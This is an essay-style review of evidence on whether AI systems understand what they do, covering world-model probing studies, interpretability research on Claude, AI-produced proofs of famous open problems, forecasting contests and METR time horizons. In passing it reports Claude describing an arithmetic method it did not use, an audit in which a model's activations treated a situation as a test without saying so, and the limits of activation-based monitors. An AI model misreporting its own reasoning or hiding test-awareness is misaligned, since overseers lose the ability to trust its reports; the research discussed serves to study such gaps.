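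These studies show that a system trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can learn a model of what produced the sequence. But Othello is simple, with 64 squares and a few rules, and the network had 20 million games to learn from. Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 112,000 games between people playing to win. That version predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, and the best probe misread 9.4% of the board's squares.

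### Manhattan streets and planetary orbits

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues describe the taxi-route system they built, whose implied map had impossible streets. They trained several models on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. One training set contained about 120 million tokens of shortest routes, and another contained about 4.7 billion tokens of random drives. The models chose legal turns more than 99% of the time, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations.

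Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models treated two routes alike when both had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. With an accurate map, the same continuations would be open to both, but the models often accepted a turn after one route and rejected it after the other. A model can therefore represent the current intersection, which is what the probe measured, without accurately representing how the streets connect.

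The distorted map affected what the models could do. When the researchers gave the shortest-route model a 1% chance at each turn of being sent down a different legal street, the share of routes it completed fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds. The training routes averaged about 40 turns, so about a third of its routes (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) would have included a detour. The model must therefore have failed almost every time it was diverted.

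A model trained on random drives handled detours better, although its implied map also had impossible streets. Random drives cover situations that shortest routes never include, but the model also trained on about 40 times as much data, so the comparison can't show which difference helped.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts orbits learns the law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find one that fit its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program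 found a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's.

Kepler also described planetary motion accurately without knowing the law of gravity, so this isn't unique to machines. Newton's law is valuable because it covers new cases, such as a falling apple. The orbit model had learned to predict the next position, but what it learned didn't carry over to forces.

The same team found a similar pattern in Othello. When they trained networks further to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board with the right set of legal moves. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because misreading 1.7% of squares still means about one wrong square per board. Training a network to predict the next move mainly teaches it to distinguish boards when the difference affects that move.

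Chatbots can have gaps of this kind too. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate, but it often predicted the same when the bag was transparent. Other researchers found that many such errors disappeared when they stated in the question that she could see the contents. The models could represent what she believed but had missed the fact that people can see into transparent bags.

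### Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the same logic to a commercial chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a more readable substitute that imitates parts of Claude. The substitute has 30 million "features", which often correspond to recognisable ideas, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. The team traced how features influenced one another in the substitute, then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

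The team ran such a test on a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, which they had found with a question about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin" couldn't produce that answer. But the team also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so the correct answer to the original question, "Austin", came partly from reasoning and partly from recall.

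For the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude changed the earlier words in the line to lead to "habit". In 25 other poems, the researchers added features for a word they chose, and Claude ended its line with that word 70% of the time. A system trained to predict one word at a time can therefore plan several words ahead, although the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

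Claude added 36 and 59 by running two calculations at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that it must end in 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Combining them gave 95. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude instead described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

Claude's explanation described a valid method, but not the one it had used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to calculate through one process and to explain calculations through another, by imitating explanations in their training data. This might also help explain why GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme and then break it. A model's account of its reasoning, whether impressive or foolish, is therefore weak evidence of what it understands.

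Claude also reused the "6 plus 9" feature in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped Claude predict the publication year, 1995, which is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with a "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998. A table of memorised sums would be much less useful here, because Claude first had to recognise that the citation called for addition.

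### Which findings held up in 2026

The evidence for planning in rhyme came from a private model and private tools, so other researchers couldn't fully repeat it. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried similar interventions on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and interventions at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. In the most thorough test, Jacopin replaced all of a model's activity at the line break with its activity on a nearly identical poem that needed a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

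Jacopin treats this as limiting how widely the finding applies, not as refuting it, because the models were far smaller than Claude and the tools for finding features were different. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found that larger models in the Qwen-3 family planned more successfully than smaller ones. But the Qwen-3 models did little planning when completing couplets, even though they often produced a correct rhyme. Two models can therefore write equally good rhymes even if only one of them planned the ending.

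Work on newer versions of Claude supports the finding that models use intermediate steps that don't appear in their output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed a way to read which words a model is poised to output, whether or not it outputs them. They found a small set of internal patterns that the model can report on and use flexibly in reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing.

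Max (2026), in *别睡了，Anthropic今天凌晨发的东西，可能是AGI竞赛的分水岭*, a report for the Chinese site ifeng, describes two of Anthropic's experiments. In one, Claude had to think of a sport and then name it. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. In the other, Claude had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The pattern for "nine" appeared first and the one for "seven" a few layers later, although Claude wrote only the sentence.

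The first experiment matters more for understanding, because it shows that the answer depended on the pattern. The silent arithmetic shows a sensible order of steps, but the sum was very easy. The method also links each pattern to a particular word, so it may miss ideas that no single word expresses.

### How little researchers can see

Lindsey and colleagues said their 2025 method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful cases, and even in those the method explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

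On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks, towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely, while translating internal activity into text was proving easier. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these translation tools on its models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

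*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator. One copy of a model turns activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from that description. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding them accurately. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

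However, the training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions, so a false statement could survive if it helped the second copy or did no harm. The team therefore checked the audit findings with other methods. A readable translation can suggest what a model represents, but like a probe, it doesn't by itself show that the model used the information.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in even very large models, and that earlier researchers misread the evidence. For example, he thinks a famous neuron in an image model that seemed to respond to two unrelated things, cats and cars, was detecting a V shape common to both. He presents this as a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton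 of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

If Hilton's estimate is roughly right, nobody can inspect a leading model and conclude that it lacks an understanding of, say, economics. A successful intervention shows that a representation exists and affects the output, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that a representation is absent, because the researchers may have looked for the wrong thing, as they did with black and white discs, or used a poor tool. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported in *Circuits Updates* that an improved version of Gurnee and colleagues' tool found intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than the original, which suggests that the original missed some.

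Finding that a model represents Texas as an intermediate step in getting from Dallas to Austin doesn't show that it accurately represents a company's finances or a research programme. Optimistic developers who say a model "really understands" such things are relying mostly on its behaviour, as the sceptics are.

Behaviour may also become harder to interpret. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This leaves researchers with fewer written steps to check.

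### Do patchy world models favour sceptics or forecasters?

Researchers have found internal representations that models use in board games, short chains of facts, small sums and some rhymes. They have also found distorted representations in navigation and orbital mechanics, though mostly in small models trained on a single kind of data. On the model-based reading of "understanding", these findings support the premise that good performance can overstate what a system understands, but they don't show how often that happens in the best current models.

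The detour experiment is the best evidence that distorted internal models could keep a system from reaching superhuman ability. A system that plans well only under familiar conditions will struggle to run a factory or a long research project, where unexpected changes are common. If a system's internal map includes streets that don't exist, more training on the usual routes may never expose the error.

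But a representation doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Newton's law of gravity is only approximately true, yet engineers used it to send people to the Moon. The model trained on random drives also coped better with detours, even though its internal map contained impossible streets. And an AI system with access to a real street map can use that instead of the one in its activations. How much the distortions matter to a forecast depends on whether they affect the work in question and whether the system can detect and correct them.

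Some evidence suggests that representations improve as models grow. Larger Qwen-3 models plan better, and Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of its internal features across English, French and Chinese than a smaller model did. Features shared across languages are less tied to particular wording. These findings slightly support superintelligence forecasts, but they cover only a few skills, and neither shows whether larger models handle changed conditions better.

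Repeating the detour test on successive generations of leading models, with tasks closer to real work, would provide the most useful evidence for either side. If models got better at ordinary cases but still failed whenever they had to depart from the usual approach, sceptics would have a good reason to expect the problem to last. If those failures shrank at about the same rate as ordinary errors, the distorted maps of 2024 would be of little use in predicting when superintelligence might arrive.

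## Solved open problems and predictions of future events

In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and drew level with professional forecasters. These results are the best evidence so far against premise 2, the claim that measured performance overstates what the systems understand. A sceptic can attribute a high test score to leaked questions, or to an internal model that works only on familiar cases. Those explanations are harder to apply here, because a system can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written or the outcome of an event that hadn't happened yet.

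Someone can accept that an AI-written proof is correct and still doubt that the system understood it. And a system that does understand mathematics might be poor at everything else. It takes different evidence to show that a result is real, that the system understands it, and that the ability will carry over to other fields.

### Navier–Stokes, VP ≠ VNP and Aaronson–Ambainis

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with part of the fluid reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that such a breakdown can happen. Its example is a vortex that Smithsonian Magazine describes as spiraling inward and stretching out like spaghetti. TVP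 World notes that a smooth external force acts on the fluid, which the prize problem allows.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents using an unreleased model found the Navier–Stokes proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents took 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, and that GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. Lean is a programming language for proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step against fixed logical rules, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

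In November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved that the breakdown can happen without an external force. They used AI heavily and checked their proof in Lean.

VP ≠ VNP is a simpler relative of P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. It compares two formulas that turn a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In an n × n grid both formulas have an enormous number of terms, but shortcuts make the determinant quick to compute. The theorem says that no such shortcut exists for the permanent. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bound that Anthropic proved in November, which amounts to at least

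n^(c (log n)^(1/3))

additions and multiplications, where c is a positive constant. The exponent keeps growing as n grows, so the number of operations eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. According to Zhang (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, an internal version of Claude found this proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. OpenAI released its own proof, also with a Lean version, about four hours later.

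The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is about quantum computers. Suppose a formula takes many yes-or-no inputs and gives a value between 0 and 1 that varies a good deal from one set of inputs to another. The conjecture is that at least one input must then have a noticeable influence on the value, however many inputs there are. The minimum influence depends on the formula's degree d, which measures its complexity. A startup called Physical Superintelligence proved that some input has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶.

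An ordinary computer can therefore imitate a quantum one by looking up the most influential input, then the next, until the answer is nearly certain, so a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer look-ups. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says that the company ran its own software on an internal Claude model, and that he doesn't know how much the software contributed. The proof has a Lean version. Experts have also read and understood it, and four of them have written a guide to it.

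### What Claude contributed to the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, would limit how irregular the prime numbers can be. If each whole number x above 1 had a 1/ln x chance of being prime, there would be about 78,627 primes up to a million. The true number is 78,498, about 130 fewer. If the hypothesis is true, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which for a million is 1,000.

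On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, summarises Alpöge's four-page note about it, from which the main steps can be reconstructed:

1. Mathematicians had already proved a similar statement about curves in finite number systems, where the task is to show that a curve doesn't have too many points. One proof, by Stepanov, uses repeated roots. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, and a root that occurs ten times counts as ten. If every point on the curve is a tenfold root of that polynomial, the curve has at most 100 points.
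2. This method doesn't work directly for ordinary primes, because whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated root.
3. Alpöge steered the search. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that he guided it from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together.
4. Claude suggested a substitute for the repeated roots, a long chain of "theta lifts". A theta lift turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a related function with another kind. The more primes the argument has to cover, the longer the chain.
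5. Alpöge and Claude then worked out the details, drawing on methods from across number theory. The Lean version contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in 17 million lines of code.

Alpöge calls the chain of theta lifts the decisive idea and credits it to Claude. If he is right, Claude did much more than fill in the details of a human plan. But he works for Anthropic, and he published the note the day after the company's stock-market debut, so there is some reason for caution about how he divides the credit.

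Readers don't have to take his word that the proof is correct. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers report that dozens of people compiled the proof's code, that two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several separately written checkers accepted it. Two of those checkers come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept an invalid proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that nobody has had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean check, although several results without one have failed.

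### Could a huge search succeed without insight?

Because a computer can check a proof, a sceptic may say that an AI only has to generate vast numbers of attempts and keep the one that passes. On this view, the checker makes the result reliable, and the AI finds the proof through computing power, as the chess computer Deep Blue found its moves.

Blind search can't explain these results, though. Suppose each step of a proof had only ten possible continuations, and testing a complete sequence took a single token. OpenAI's 130 billion tokens would be enough to try every sequence of 11 steps, but not every sequence of 12. Real proofs are far longer and offer many more choices at each step. The agents must have rejected nearly all the possibilities without trying them.

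Lean also gives little guidance about which possibilities to reject. It can confirm that a step is valid, but not that the step helps prove the theorem, and infinitely many valid steps don't help. A system that finds a proof therefore needs a good sense of which ideas are promising, which people usually call insight when a mathematician has it. On an ability-based account of understanding, it doesn't matter if a sceptic prefers another word for the machine's version.

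The objection is stronger as a warning about reliability. OpenAI had its agents work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, and more than half of the roughly 300 billion tokens they wrote went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. It announced a solution to one Millennium problem. The effort cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, on a much smaller budget, failed on nearly all the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős. Anyone who hears only about the successes will overestimate how often such systems succeed. The failures are a reason to be cautious about forecasts that assume dependable AI researchers, but they don't make the successful proofs less impressive.

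### How new was the mathematics?

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, argued in September 2026 that AI companies were exaggerating. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, an article for MIT Technology Review, they wrote that the recent mathematical results were less novel than they first looked, and that words such as "superintelligence" make the companies' products seem powerful while helping the companies avoid responsibility for them.

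Gebru and Bender's article mentions a mathematical breakthrough from Anthropic, probably a summer result about the Riemann zeta function, and a later one from OpenAI, probably the Navier–Stokes proof. The article came out on 22 September, so they could not have considered the subsequent proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, VP ≠ VNP or the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

Their description fits the earlier Anthropic result fairly well. Scientific American made a similar point in its headline, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, although the article called the work AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes. Anthropic presented the result as a sign that Claude can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

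The evidence on Navier–Stokes is mixed. Alpöge and Buckmaster had worked on related fluid equations for almost a year, using AI extensively. The mathematician Terence Tao welcomed their September results as a remarkable achievement, but Tao (2026) also traced the strategy to earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI says that its proof is significantly different and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. However, Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI says it can't rule out that anonymised data from this use helped improve its models, though it considers that unlikely.

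An open problem can therefore also be contaminated if people who are close to solving it use the same company's tools. Even a rumour that a problem has been solved can help, because it suggests that the problem is within reach. OpenAI started its attempt after hearing that someone had solved two Millennium problems.

The results that followed are harder to criticise for limited novelty. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She said the proof relies on a completely new and bizarre code, and called it "alien craziness". The proofs of VP ≠ VNP also avoid Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that mathematicians had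 built to answer a closely related question.

Matrix multiplication is an even clearer case. The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n grids of numbers grows roughly as n^ω, and researchers had been trying to find ω since the late 1960s. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω is 2. In November, OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. A system that could only repeat what experts had written would have been much more likely to answer 2.

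New results can still come from known methods. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says that the November proof for fluids without an external force follows one of the routes that experts expected to work. So does much good human mathematics. Few mathematicians would count as understanding mathematics if combining known methods to answer a question nobody else could answer weren't enough.

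### Do the systems understand what they prove?

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish *logical* proofs, which a mechanical procedure can check, from *intelligible* proofs, which also let mathematicians see why the theorem is true and use the ideas elsewhere. In the past, logical proofs were usually intelligible too, because nobody could produce a long and complicated one without grasping its main ideas. AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI had answered the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet fully solved it.

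They are writing about what mathematicians gain from a proof, which is separate from what the system understands. A student can fail to follow a lecturer who understands the subject. But their distinction suggests checking the AI's work for the abilities that the ability-based account requires, especially transfer and explanation.

Claude's chain of theta lifts is good evidence of transfer, because a system that had only memorised Stepanov's proof couldn't have produced it. Claude found a substitute for repeated roots in a part of mathematics where they have no direct counterpart.

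The evidence that AI can explain these results is weaker. Alpöge's written version of the Riemann proof, which he drafted with Claude, ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. He says he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument, and Maier wrote shortly after the announcement that nobody could explain all of it. Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. But when she asked Astra what one part of the construction achieved, it combined claims from all over the paper into an explanation that the paper lacked.

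A written explanation may not match the proof that the computer checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to its written proof. The Lean version still establishes the theorem, but readers can't assume that the written version explains it. This mismatch is a little like Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaccurate account of its own arithmetic.

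Mathematicians are making some progress toward a readable version of the Riemann proof. The number theorist Rubinstein (2026) used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page guide that reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements that still need readable proofs. A shortened Lean proof followed on 25 November. If later versions become short enough to teach, and models do most of the shortening, that would be evidence that the models can explain proofs as well as produce them.

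Torres also reports that on the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several people had used different AI models to find problems in it. The draft was in ordinary prose, so the models had no Lean kernel to check which steps were valid. If the problems are real, the models followed a long, unfamiliar argument well enough to find where it failed.

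These results make it very hard to argue that the systems have no mathematical understanding in the ability-based sense. They are much weaker evidence about understanding in the model-based sense, because a finished proof doesn't show what the model represented while producing it. They also can't show how consistent the understanding is from one idea to another. A system might transfer one idea very well and still misuse a simpler one elsewhere in the same project, and the checker would remove the mistake before anyone saw it.

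### Forecasting contests

Predictions of future events test models on questions that logical proof can't settle. For example, a forecaster has to estimate how likely a government is to fall by a certain date, using incomplete and partly misleading information.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, and AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that no AI had won before. A contest winner may have been lucky, especially among many entrants, so a comparison between teams is more informative. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring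 2026, but a year before that it was 20 points.

Metaculus usually scores such comparisons logarithmically. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability of p and the bots gave it q, the professionals' lead is 100 × ln(p/q). A lead of 20 points means that when the bots gave the outcome a 50% chance, the professionals typically gave it about 61%. With a lead of 0.26 points, the professionals would typically have given it 50.1%.

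The bots can't have memorised these outcomes, but they may have relied on other people's judgement. News reports contain expert opinions, and betting markets publish odds. A bot that collected such estimates and averaged them sensibly could forecast well with only a shallow understanding of the events. Its forecasts would then depend on people's forecasts, which would limit how far it could surpass them. But professional forecasters use the same information, and weighing conflicting sources is a large part of their skill. Researchers could find out how much the bots contribute themselves by comparing both teams on questions that have no betting market or published forecast.

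The speed of the change also matters for premise 4, that the missing understanding won't arrive on the forecast schedule. Anyone who took the 20-point gap of spring 2025 as a lasting sign of poor judgement would have been wrong within a year.

### Does the ability carry over, and does discovery get harder?

Success in contests about world events suggests that progress extends beyond mathematics, and the mathematical systems provide some evidence for this too. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model that disproved an old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics. The Riemann and VP ≠ VNP proofs came from versions of Claude, which is also a chatbot and programming assistant. But a model that does well in mathematics isn't necessarily as good at other work, as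 the low scores on GDPx's professional tasks showed.

Gautam Mukunda, a Bloomberg columnist, doubts that the success will spread far. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) accepts the Navier–Stokes proof but argues that programming, mathematics and weather forecasting suit AI because they offer plenty of data, fast feedback and clear right answers. Curing cancer doesn't offer these, because experiments on living systems take years. People apply intelligence first where feedback is best, so the remaining problems are those where extra intelligence helps less.

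He adds that discoveries become harder as knowledge grows. The physicist Paul Dirac said in 1975 that second-rate physicists had once found it easy to do first-rate work, while first-rate physicists now struggled to do second-rate work. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

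In his 24 September column, Mukunda wrote that the power of intelligence was unlikely to keep climbing. Over the next two months, AI solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This counts against a general slowdown, but only slightly against his main argument, because mathematics is one of the fields he said would suit AI. The forecasting contests are a somewhat better test of that argument, because world events give slower and noisier feedback than a proof checker, and the bots still caught up. However, developers can train bots on thousands of past events with known outcomes, while few such records exist for new cancer treatments.

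In Mukunda's chip industry example, research effort grew 18-fold over half a century, or about 6% a year, and with that growth chip density kept doubling for decades. AI could increase research effort much faster than universities can train people. Forecasters such as Davidson and Houlden already include diminishing returns in their model, as Mukunda acknowledges, so his point is a reason to examine their numbers.

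Physical limits would constrain what a superintelligence could achieve once it existed. Mukunda notes that the laboratory at Los Alamos, with its famous physicists, accounted for 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. A superintelligence would also need factories, experiments and time, which is a good reason to doubt predictions that AI will transform medicine within a few years. Whether current systems understand enough to lead to a superintelligence is a separate question.

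## AI at real work, its reliability and its judgement

An AI that searches for proofs can fail on most problems and still become famous for solving one. But employers usually need a worker who completes ordinary tasks nearly every time and can tell which tasks are worth doing. Forecasts that rely on recursive self-improvement depend on AI having the same reliability and judgement, because they assume it will take over the daily work of an AI company's researchers.

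### How METR measures a time horizon

According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains how METR calculates it.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" uses 170 tasks in software engineering and machine-learning research. One of the shortest, choosing which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. A task that takes about an hour is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

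Skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, made more than 800 timed attempts. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt affects less. Each AI then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each AI, the team fitted a curve that can be written as

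P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where P is the chance of success, t is the task's length and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, P is 50%. The constant β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose β is 0.6. An 80% chance of success requires β(log₂ h − log₂ t) to equal ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386, so the task must be 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than h, the 50% horizon. Since 2^2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about one fifth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 8 hours. If the same curve held at the extremes, the model would reach 99% only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less. However, Kwa and colleagues say they have too little data to measure horizons at very high success rates.

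The measured time horizons were four to six times shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. For example, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon as 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%.

METR's horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI takes to do it. A model with a 40-hour horizon might finish a task of that difficulty in one hour, or fail after ten.

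OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of about two seconds, and its o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of 228 tasks and found faster growth, with a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

### How solid the measurement is

Estimates for individual models are uncertain. In the larger set of tasks, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Changing the tasks and testing software raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%. By March 2026 the test was nearly too easy to measure the best models, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as between 5.3 and 66 hours.

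Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people 2 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart. But Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

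*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), also supports the rate of growth. It allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size would shift a forecast by a little over four months. The error could be worse if METR's stronger human testers took on the harder tasks, because that could distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

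METR's time horizons also depend on which people it timed. Kwa and colleagues gave some tasks on METR's own software to both outside contractors and the code's maintainers, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AIs' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, so a one-hour horizon means work that would take a capable newcomer roughly an hour, though someone who knows the code might do it in ten minutes.

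The horizon can grow very quickly without an equally large change in what a model understands. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple model in which, as in the Tower of Hanoi, one wrong step ruins the whole task. If each of n steps fails with a small probability ε, the chance of success is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to 50% when n is about 0.69/ε. An AI that makes a mistake once in 100 steps therefore has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one that makes a mistake once in 1,000 has a horizon of about 690, although both may know how to do exactly the same things.

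A sceptic could fairly say that the chart doesn't measure growing intelligence. A forecaster could reply that a long project is made of many steps, so an AI that makes fewer mistakes really can do longer projects.

The simple model predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about a third, of the 50% horizon, but the measured figure is a quarter or less, so some tasks must be harder for an AI than their length suggests. The model also leaves out agents' ability to recover from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed attempts by GPT-4, and 12 failed because GPT-4 kept repeating something that hadn't worked. Only 2 of 32 failures by OpenAI's later o1 had this cause, but o1 gave up too early in 16 of them.

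### A week of checkable work, and weaker judgement

In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in the full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

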